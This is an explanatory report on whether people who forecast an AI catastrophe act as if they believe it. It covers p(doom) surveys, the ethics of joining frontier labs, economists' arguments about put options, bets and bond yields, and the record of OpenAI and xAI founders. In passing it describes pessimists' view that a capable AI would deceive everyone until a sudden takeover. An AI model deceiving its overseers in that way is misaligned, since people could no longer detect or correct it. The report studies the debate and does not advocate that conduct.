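# Do people who expect an AI catastrophe act as if they believe it?

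## What the charge of inconsistency says and how it can be tested

In September 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, said publicly that AI could kill every human being. They were replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the same fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend), put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Hubinger and Marks stayed in their jobs. Axios printed the three statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, along with the critics' answer that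 AI companies hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them.

Many readers did not believe that people who warn of an AI catastrophe really expect one. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, reports that some explained the warnings as a public-relations campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to lift share prices. Others thought nobody could hold such a belief, because anyone who did would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

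The dispute is older than that week and extends well beyond Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was publishing papers on AI and extinction by 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI belonged alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* noted. All three companies continued to train more capable models.

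In this report, catastrophic AI risk means the chance that advanced AI kills most people or permanently takes control away from humanity. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability of such a catastrophe. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models. A safety advocate is anyone who says publicly that the risk is substantial and works, gives money or campaigns because of it. Hubinger and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are both safety advocates by this definition.

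### How large a risk people say they see

Published values of p(doom) range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, but warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent loss of control. Such lists also leave out the dates and conditions attached to the estimates. The same list puts Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and that nobody knows how to estimate it.

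People treat Amodei's much-repeated figure the same way. In the interview that *The three main doctrines* quotes, he was describing something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and he included harm that people, organisations and states might do with AI as well as failures of the AI itself. Hubinger, by contrast, was talking about extinction by a deadline and through a particular route. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he wrote that present models pose little risk; he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors.

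More laboratory staff gave figures that autumn in filmed interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarised the first twelve interviews. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that they do not represent the laboratories as a whole and that safety teams are overrepresented.

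Surveys collect estimates from people who never volunteered one. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, 19,874 invitations produced 1,580 usable responses. Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high answers, with about a quarter putting the chance at 25% or more. Nine in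 ten people on the mailing list did not reply, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from frontier laboratories.

The most recent expert survey, Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used a more specific question. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, members of a standing panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year span. They gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

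| Who | Figure | Probability of what | Period and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median panel expert | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030, 2050, 2100, if progress is slow | Forecasting Research |
| Median panel expert | 1%, 5%, 10% | The same | By 2030, 2050, 2100, if progress is rapid | Forecasting Research |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date | Portfolio |
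| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Hindustan Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | Smartmania |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, misuse included | None reported | *The three main doctrines* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None reported | Smartmania |

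The figure 10% appears in most of these rows and means something different almost every time. Hubinger is far more worried than the median expert on the panel, who even in the rapid future sees only a 5% chance that a catastrophe kills 10% of humanity by 2050, let alone all of it. Other headline numbers have little to do with doom. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years under business as usual, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

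Nobody has measured these probabilities. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate of an unprecedented event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear it like the odds of a plane crash. This difference probably accounts for some of the disbelief. A passenger who learned that one flight in ten crashes would get off the plane, and a reader who takes Hubinger's number in that sense expects him to do the equivalent.

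### Three charges in one

"They can't really believe it" may be an accusation of insincerity (they don't believe what they say), bad reasoning (they believe it but act contrary to it) or wrongdoing (they believe it but impose the risk on everyone else anyway). People switch between the three in a single post, and evidence for one is often useless for another.

The critics' evidence of insincerity is mostly motive. Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios noted that many people took the post for either a gaffe or fear marketing. But a motive to lie does not prove that someone is lying. Goedecke replies that people in this circle have been stating the same beliefs for two decades, since the subject was pure science fiction. That is decent evidence that Yudkowsky is sincere, but weaker evidence for an executive who joined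 after the field became lucrative. It is also hard to see what a company gains when its own alignment lead announces that it has no plan. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. That suspicion is a fair reason to look for other evidence, but her salary alone cannot show whether she means what she says.

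The charge of bad reasoning is different, because the critic accepts that people hold the belief and looks for conduct that conflicts with it. Members of the public who fear AI can use chatbots without inconsistency, since one person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and leaves the risk unchanged. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

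Sources disagree on whether the same excuse covers the people who build AI. The Next Web thought it did, and called their position a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes that stopping alone would help. But according to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, the excuse fails for a chief executive who could order a halt, though it may still hold for an engineer who can't.

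Newport, a computer scientist, made the charge of wrongdoing without softening it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. As he read the September posts, Anthropic's staff had said that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably could not keep it from going off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping. Newport does not think AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent, though he thinks they can do a great deal of lesser harm. His disbelief barely weakens the accusation, because a man who points what he believes is a loaded gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger has done something terrible even if the gun is empty.

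The charges also conflict with one another. If Hubinger secretly thinks there is no risk, he is lying, but he isn't knowingly gambling with anyone's life. Proof of his sincerity would clear him of lying but make the gambling charge more serious. And someone can reason correctly from their beliefs to an action and still do wrong, if nobody may do that to other people without asking them.

None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. If every employee of Anthropic turned out to be lying, outsiders could no longer rely on their testimony. That would be a loss, because laboratory staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. But the technical arguments about alignment would be no better or worse. Newport's doubts about what language models can do are relevant to those arguments in a way that Hubinger's career is not.

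### A test for people who weigh outcomes

To convict anyone of bad reasoning a critic needs a standard of good reasoning. For someone who judges acts by their consequences, there is a simple one. Take two acts, A and B. A is the better act if the reduction in risk it brings, times what is at stake, exceeds its extra cost:

(risk if B − risk if A) × what is at stake > cost of A − cost of B

Both sides must be in the same unit, such as lives. The difference in the first bracket is the counterfactual effect of choosing A, meaning how much A changes the outcome compared with what would have happened otherwise. A researcher who would be replaced within a week by someone equally able has very little counterfactual effect, good or bad. Costs include forgone benefits as well as lost pay. Amodei hopes AI can bring about a world without poverty or disease, and for anyone who shares that hope, halting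 AI would mean forgoing large benefits.

P(doom) does not appear in the inequality. It limits how far the risk can be reduced, since a 2% risk cannot fall by three percentage points, but one person's influence is so small that this limit almost never matters.

Consider two people who both put the risk at 20%, each deciding whether to join a frontier laboratory. The first thinks that her joining would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, from 20% to 19.999%. The second thinks that his joining would raise it by as much, to 20.001%. With 8 billion lives at stake, the sum is

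8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000

so she expects to save 80,000 lives by joining and he expects to cost 80,000. Their salaries hardly register beside that. She should join, he should stay away, and both would be acting exactly as they believe. Now add a third person whose p(doom) is only 2% but who agrees with the first about the effect of joining. She also expects to save 80,000 lives, and she should join too.

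The level of p(doom) matters to someone who thinks of the effect as a share of the risk. Removing one twenty-thousandth of a 20% risk saves 80,000 expected lives, while removing the same share of a 2% risk saves 8,000, which is a smaller benefit but still a positive one.

The argument "you think there's a 20% chance that everyone dies, therefore you must resign" is missing a premise about what resigning would do. Much of the disagreement among safety advocates is about that premise. Some follow an inside strategy and try to reduce the risk by gaining influence within companies or governments, often because they accept the race argument that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people had better build it first. Others follow an outside strategy of protest, lawsuits, legislation or other public pressure, and many of them want a pause, a halt to training more capable models. Two people with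 the same p(doom) can choose different strategies and each think the other is making things worse.

The test has an obvious weakness because nobody can observe a change of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of catastrophe. A researcher might be unsure which of the first two people she resembles. If she gives 55% to the view that her joining would help and 45% to the view that it would do equal harm, she expects to save 8,000 lives on balance. If she reverses the percentages, she expects to cause 8,000 deaths on balance. A good salary could easily make her ten percentage points too optimistic, which would turn a reason to stay away into a reason to join, and she might never notice.

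Many people also hold that some acts are wrong whatever their expected effect, and for them the inequality applies only to choices among the remaining acts. Violence is the usual example. A believer who refuses to bomb a data centre may think that bombing would backfire, or that it is wrong whatever its effect. Either reason is a complete answer to the readers Goedecke describes.

Limits like these can also apply to the people building AI. Arguably, nobody may expose 8 billion people to a serious chance of death without their consent, however good the odds look to the person taking the risk. NDTV raised a mild version of this argument, that a choice to accept the risk for the sake of the benefits arguably deserves a more democratic process. A safety advocate who treats sabotage as absolutely forbidden but defends building the technology by its expected effects needs to explain the difference.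 There may be a good explanation, since many moral traditions distinguish between intending harm and risking it.

### What real inconsistency would look like

The clearest sign of inconsistency is a choice that is worse than the alternatives by the person's own stated beliefs. According to Smartmania, Nanda has said that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. By that standard, he would be inconsistent if he lost that belief and stayed. Similarly, someone who builds AI only because rivals would build it anyway ought to prefer that everybody stopped, and ought to be willing to tell legislators so. Silence on that point, or lobbying against rules that would bind all the companies at once, would be hard to square with this race argument.

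Another sign is a gap between what people say in public and what they say in private. If insiders are hyping the danger, we would expect them to talk it up to reporters and dismiss it among themselves. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers do the reverse, softening their language for the press and expressing fear in private. He is one witness with a grievance against his former employers, so letters, internal messages and testimony under oath would be stronger evidence.

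Another possible inconsistency is reasoning that changes with a person's financial interests. People have had many good reasons to change their minds about AI in the last few years. A change is suspicious, though, when someone's view of what is safe or necessary shifts just as they acquire a stake in a company, without new evidence to explain it, and always in the direction that benefits them financially. Checking this requires dated statements from before and after they acquired the stake. Costly signals are also useful evidence. These are acts too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief they express, such as giving up valuable shares. Such an act is good evidence of sincerity. Staying in a well-paid job is much weaker evidence of insincerity, since a person who sincerely thinks the job lowers the risk would also stay.

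## The economists' challenge: if AI may end the world, why not bet on it?

The economist Tyler Cowen judges people's sincerity by what they own. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that effective altruists will master almost any subject except finance. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members include many AI safety advocates. Cowen argued that anyone who expects disaster should be "short the market", meaning that they should hold something that gains value when prices fall. He says that when he asks effective altruists whether they have thought about this, he mostly hears excuses.

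By August 2026 Cowen had a specific trade in mind. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he tells worriers to keep most of their money in ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put is the right to sell a share or an index at a fixed price until a fixed date. Cowen means puts whose fixed price is far below the current market price. These are cheap and work like insurance: they expire worthless in most years but can pay many times their cost in a crash. Few worriers, if any, make this trade. Cowen suspects that they are fooling themselves rather than lying, and that deep down they expect AI to have some significant costs but nothing much worse.

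### Could a pessimist collect in time?

Cowen argues that put options would pay off before the catastrophe, when other investors recognise that doom might be coming. He thinks most of the bad scenarios pass through stages of great alarm well before everyone dies. This is his reply to the many people who tell him that nobody can short the apocalypse, though they are right that nobody could collect after dying. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, published on Marginal Revolution in October 2024, he suggested using the winnings to relieve suffering in Somalia for the few years that remained.

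This disposes of the objection in its simple form, but it also changes what the trade is about. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $30 if the market crashes within the year, and that its price reflects a 1 in 30 chance of a crash. Someone who thinks AI adds one percentage point to that chance expects to get back

30 × (1/30 + 0.01) = $1.30

for each dollar, and should probably buy. Someone who thinks AI adds a tenth of a point expects $1.03, and the seller's margin would probably eat the three cents. What counts is the chance of a visible crash that arrives in time to be useful. Two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about that completely.

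At a conference in Berkeley, several pessimists told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise because a sufficiently capable AI would deceive everyone. He replied that they were predicting the failure of their own arguments. If prices won't fall even partly in advance, he argued, then neither future events nor further thought will persuade even a few more investors. He wondered why anybody should hold a view so unlikely to convince others.

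I think he moves too quickly here from persuading people to moving prices.

Fear of AI has spread a good deal since October 2024, and Anthropic's staff issued their warnings while the company was preparing to go public. Cowen could answer that investors' views are the ones that matter, and that investors remain unconvinced. But a fund manager who privately agreed with Hubinger would have little reason to sell. He would lose his job if he were wrong, and even if he were right, he would gain only if other managers came to agree while there was still time to spend the money.

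Another reply is that AI shares may go on rising until the end. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes in the August post, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. He argues that shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. A November 2024 essay from the blog Model Thinking, reposted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), likewise argues that a portfolio for the end times should consist of shares its owner hopes will rise. Cowen's combination of shares and puts answers Chivers's first objection but not his second, since its owner would still profit from a boom. Cowen also says that shares are easy bets, because they earn a normal return even for someone whose view of AI is completely wrong. He is right that buying them is weak evidence of what someone believes.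 A pessimist who got rich on Nvidia, the chipmaker, has shown that he expected AI to matter, but plenty of optimists expected that too.

Timing is another problem. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If the price doubles first, he has lost as much as he staked, and his broker may close the position before the crash he predicted. Cowen points out that buying puts without borrowed money avoids this, because the buyer can lose only what he paid. But a person who thinks the danger is spread over two decades might spend $10,000 a year, or $200,000 in total, on options that expire worthless. A well-paid researcher could afford that, but a campaigner probably couldn't.

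Either of them might also have a better use for the money. Buying puts does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a safety advocate who judges acts by their consequences should buy them only if the winnings would do more good later than a donation would do today. They might, because an AI scare that sank the market would also sink the AI shares behind much of the movement's funding, just when legislators were most willing to listen. Still, giving $10,000 to a campaign instead of spending it on puts does not show that someone doubts the danger.

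### Paying the pessimist first

In a bet on extinction itself, the optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world is still there. Bryan Caplan, another economist, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by the start of January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth then, or if a person deliberately used an AI under their control to destroy the world.

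The money doubles in thirteen years, so the yearly interest rate, after inflation, is

(200 / 100)^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

Caplan made the same calculation and described the arrangement as mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky has in effect taken out a loan that he need not repay if humanity dies, but extinction would cancel any other loan too. If a bank would have lent him $100 for thirteen years at 4% above inflation, he should have preferred the bank, whatever he believed about AI.

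If no bank would, we can work out how worried a person must be before Caplan's offer becomes attractive. Someone content to borrow $100 at 3% above inflation if AI posed no danger would owe $147 after thirteen years. Owing $200 only if the world survives costs him the same on average when the chance of survival is 147/200, or about 73%. He should therefore accept only if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above 27%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade, taken at face value, is well below that threshold. Most safety advocates who turn down this bet are acting consistently with their stated probabilities.

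The terms have since become harsher for pessimists. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Because the bet runs for less than four years, the interest rate is at least 19% a year, and by the same reasoning Colbourn should have accepted only if he put the chance of extinction above roughly 44%. Caplan says that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him in the nine years between the two bets.

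Neither bet is big enough to prove much. Yudkowsky received $100, and the terms jokingly required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets. With larger sums, the optimist needs some assurance of repayment, but a pessimist who locks up $200 as security for the $100 he receives has less to spend before the world ends than he started with.

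### What the fear of extinction should do to interest rates

Cowen also treats market prices as a kind of referendum on AI catastrophe, and thinks they give the pessimists no support. The most careful version of this argument is about bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set it out in an essay of January 2023, which Cowen passed on to his readers in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be fabulously rich soon have little reason either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, and borrowers must offer a higher interest rate to attract them. A standard formula in economics expresses this:

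r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer a pleasure now to the same pleasure next year), δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. The multiplier σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to low consumption followed by high consumption. Chow and colleagues combine ρ and δ into one term.

To use the formula on a p(doom), one has to turn it into a yearly risk. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 20%, the chance of surviving all ten is 80%, so

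(1 − δ)^10 = 0.8, which gives δ ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2% a year. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and σ equal to 1, the interest rate would be 3% without the AI risk and 5.2% with it. Explosive growth has a much larger effect. If everyone expected AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are badly wrong or it will probably be decades before there is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They added that if investors are wrong, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone, and anyone worried about AI could borrow cheaply and spend the money on safety.

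Low interest rates in 2022 were good evidence that investors did not expect growth of 30% a year, but they could not show whether investors put the risk of extinction at 0% or 10%. With no AI risk included, the formula gives 3% where the true figure was 1.6%, an error of 1.4 points. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade adds only about one point, so it could easily go undetected. Extinction risk is even harder to detect in a long bond, because a 20% risk that falls entirely in the next ten years adds only 0.7 points a year to a 30-year rate.

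The evidence behind the formula has the same imbalance, with much more on growth than on extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade or more, although the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists added inflation forecasts from 89 countries and found a similar link. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals who learned something about their own chances of dying, and on a few Cold War papers in which people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. They consider the disaster studies severely limited. A disaster that people survive may even push rates down, because frightened people save more.

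Low interest rates also don't explain why nobody trades on the danger. Like the fund manager with his shares, a bond trader who expects extinction profits only if other traders become frightened before it happens. So low rates may mean that investors don't expect others to panic in the next few years, which is compatible with almost any view of the danger in 2035.

### Bond yields around new AI models

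A newer method is to look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, which avoids guessing what their level ought to be. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bonds around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. If AI progress makes investors expect either extinction or explosive growth, yields (the interest rates that bonds earn at their current prices) should rise.

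Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. To check whether the releases had coincided by chance with days when yields fell for other reasons, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with randomly chosen dates in the same year and controlled for economic surprises and news sentiment. The decline was concentrated around releases when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier rather than later.

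In the simplest economic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. "Extreme" covers both extinction and a world so abundant that money hardly matters, since a bond is worthless to its owner in either. The second reading would mean that investors who see a surprisingly capable new model worry less about extinction or become less hopeful of utopia. If the effects of all 30 releases were permanent and added up, investors would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance by nearly three percentage points in three years. That is more than the entire 2.2% in the example above, so it is hard to believe their estimate was high enough to fall that far.

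There are other explanations. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets and leaves the people who buy safe bonds expecting to consume less. They also consider whether AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author pursue that idea in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The choice of releases also matters, since *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep private and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

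So investors do seem to react to AI progress, but nobody can yet infer a probability of extinction from their reaction. Economists disagree about what Cowen's referendum measured.

### Pensions, debts and children

Caplan says that anyone who took AI pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the last years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so. This is an anecdote, and Caplan has bet money against the pessimists. Neither he nor Cowen offers figures on how people worried about AI save, borrow, plan for retirement or decide about having children.

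The closest real data concern people facing their own deaths. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. In another Malawian study, people who learned that they would probably live longer than they had feared invested more in farming and livestock. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings show that people change their plans when they learn something definite about how long they will live, but a gene test is much more definite than a colleague's guess that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 or 20%.

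A substantial chance of AI catastrophe may justify only a small cut in saving. Suppose someone would otherwise divide her money equally between the present and her old age, and a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to her at any level of wealth. If the chance that she lives to use her savings is s, the best share to save is s / (1 + s). That is 50% if she is certain to survive, and 44% if there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before she retires. Someone reading her bank statements would probably not notice the difference, and she might reasonably not bother to make the change. She may also have a reason to save more, because she will need the savings if AI enriches its owners but lowers wages.

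Large debts are even less appealing at a 20% chance of catastrophe, because she would still have an 80% chance of having to repay them. Few banks will lend an ordinary person a large unsecured sum for fifteen years anyway. Decisions about children are the weakest evidence of what people believe, because couples who think their child would have an 80% chance of growing up could reasonably decide either way.

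Personal finances can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a pessimist is sincere than that he is pretending. Suppose that 5% of sincere pessimists would buy Cowen's puts, but only 1% of those who are pretending. If we start by giving someone a 50% chance of being sincere, learning that he bought puts raises that chance to 83%, while learning that he didn't lowers it only to 49%. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar wherever most people, sincere or not, never buy options. Laboratory staff who keep their company shares likewise give us little evidence that they are insincere, since almost everyone with such shares has ordinary reasons to keep them.

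The test has more force against people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. By the same formula, someone who says there is a 99% chance that everyone will be dead before he retires should save about 1% of his money for old age, so paying as much as he can into a pension would need explaining.

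## OpenAI and xAI: founders who warned about AI, built it and promoted it

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said that advanced AI might destroy humanity, then founded companies to build it. They co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2015. Altman now runs it, and Musk started a rival, xAI, in 2023. They have talked about the danger for more than a decade, in public and in emails later released through a lawsuit. That record is better evidence of what they believe than anyone's pension choices could be.

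### From the first warnings to OpenAI

By 2014, Musk was calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post, he asked governments to regulate it. A few months later he told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The philosopher Émile Torres collects the more pessimistic of these remarks in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*.

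In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. OpenAI opened as a non-profit in December 2015.

The email is some evidence that Altman was sincere, since someone who only pretended to fear AI in public would have little reason to do so in private. But the warning was also part of a pitch, made before OpenAI had a product or a name. Altman was proposing a new laboratory to Musk, a very rich man who already feared AI and who later gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars.

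Torres argues that fear of AI produced the race to build it. People who believed that someone would build the technology anyway, and who trusted themselves more than the others, founded or funded one company after another until the race looked unstoppable. Some of them now ask governments to turn to them for the solution, which Torres compares to drilling a hole in a boat and then demanding to be captain. This criticism is about effects and power, so it would apply even if Altman was sincere.

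Torres also thinks that without the worriers there would probably be no race. That is harder to establish, because Google had money, researchers and commercial reasons to build AI anyway. Torres could answer that DeepMind's founders were worriers too. Salon quotes one of them, Shane Legg, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. Still, the history of OpenAI supports the weaker claim that worriers sped up the race. Altman founded the company so that Google would not get to advanced AI first, but its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google to rush out its own chatbot within months.

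### A pause letter, a Senate hearing and one sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed the letter, and Salon points out that he announced xAI four months later. He had already registered the company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out.

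When he presented xAI that July, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that it did not seem realistic. He could consistently want a pause and still build AI, just as a government can sincerely propose a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until the others sign. But he gave up little by signing the call for a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4. xAI had no model, so the halt would have given him time to catch up with OpenAI.

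The race argument also justifies building AI only if the builder is more careful than its competitors. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results, and Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher from the September 2026 dispute, called that reckless. At the launch Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that even if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who feels that way has a reason to build AI that is unrelated to making it safer. This justification is harder to reconcile with Musk's warnings than any other he has given.

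Altman did not sign the pause letter. He said it lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. On May 16, 2023, he testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed that the government license and test models above a capability threshold. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then answered that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

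Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, had organised. Hundreds of professors also signed it.

### Are the warnings advertising?

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the best-known version of the charge that AI companies' warnings also help them sell AI. It argues that calling a technology the most consequential in history is both a caution and "an investor's dream", and that a company gains an advantage over its rivals by presenting itself as the responsible one. Its main example is Anthropic, whose chief executive published a long essay on AI's dangers 17 days before the company raised $30 billion. It also names OpenAI, where more than 600 current and former employees recently sold $6.6 billion in shares.

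Some other critics cited for this view make different arguments. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, told people not to trust "self-interested billionaires", and its director, Evan Greer, asked Congress to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies. But Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) also calls the danger real and asks for strict regulation. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, objected to the word "superhuman". She argues that it reduces a human being to a performer of useful tasks, and so makes the machines look greater than they are. Her objection applies whether or not the person using the word is sincere.

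Altman and Musk warned about AI years before either had an AI model to sell, which is a problem for the simplest form of the theory that the warnings are marketing. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey was also worried, and most respondents were outside the frontier laboratories. Perhaps everyone who gives such warnings has something to gain, such as fame or grants, but the content of the warning clearly did not originate as marketing. Still, the views of Turing and Hinton can't settle whether a particular chief executive repeats it because it is useful.

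The timing of funding rounds is only weak evidence that companies warn about AI to attract investors. Suppose a company publishes one striking warning every 30 days and raises money on unrelated dates. The chance that its latest warning is no more than 17 days old when the money arrives is about 17/30, or 57%, so companies that often warn and often raise money will produce many such coincidences. Evidence that investors refused to fund AI without warnings of catastrophe would be stronger, but they do fund it. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was ridiculing the idea of extinction. Some of the employees who sold their shares may have been doing what economists say a pessimist should do, which is to take the money while there is time to spend it.

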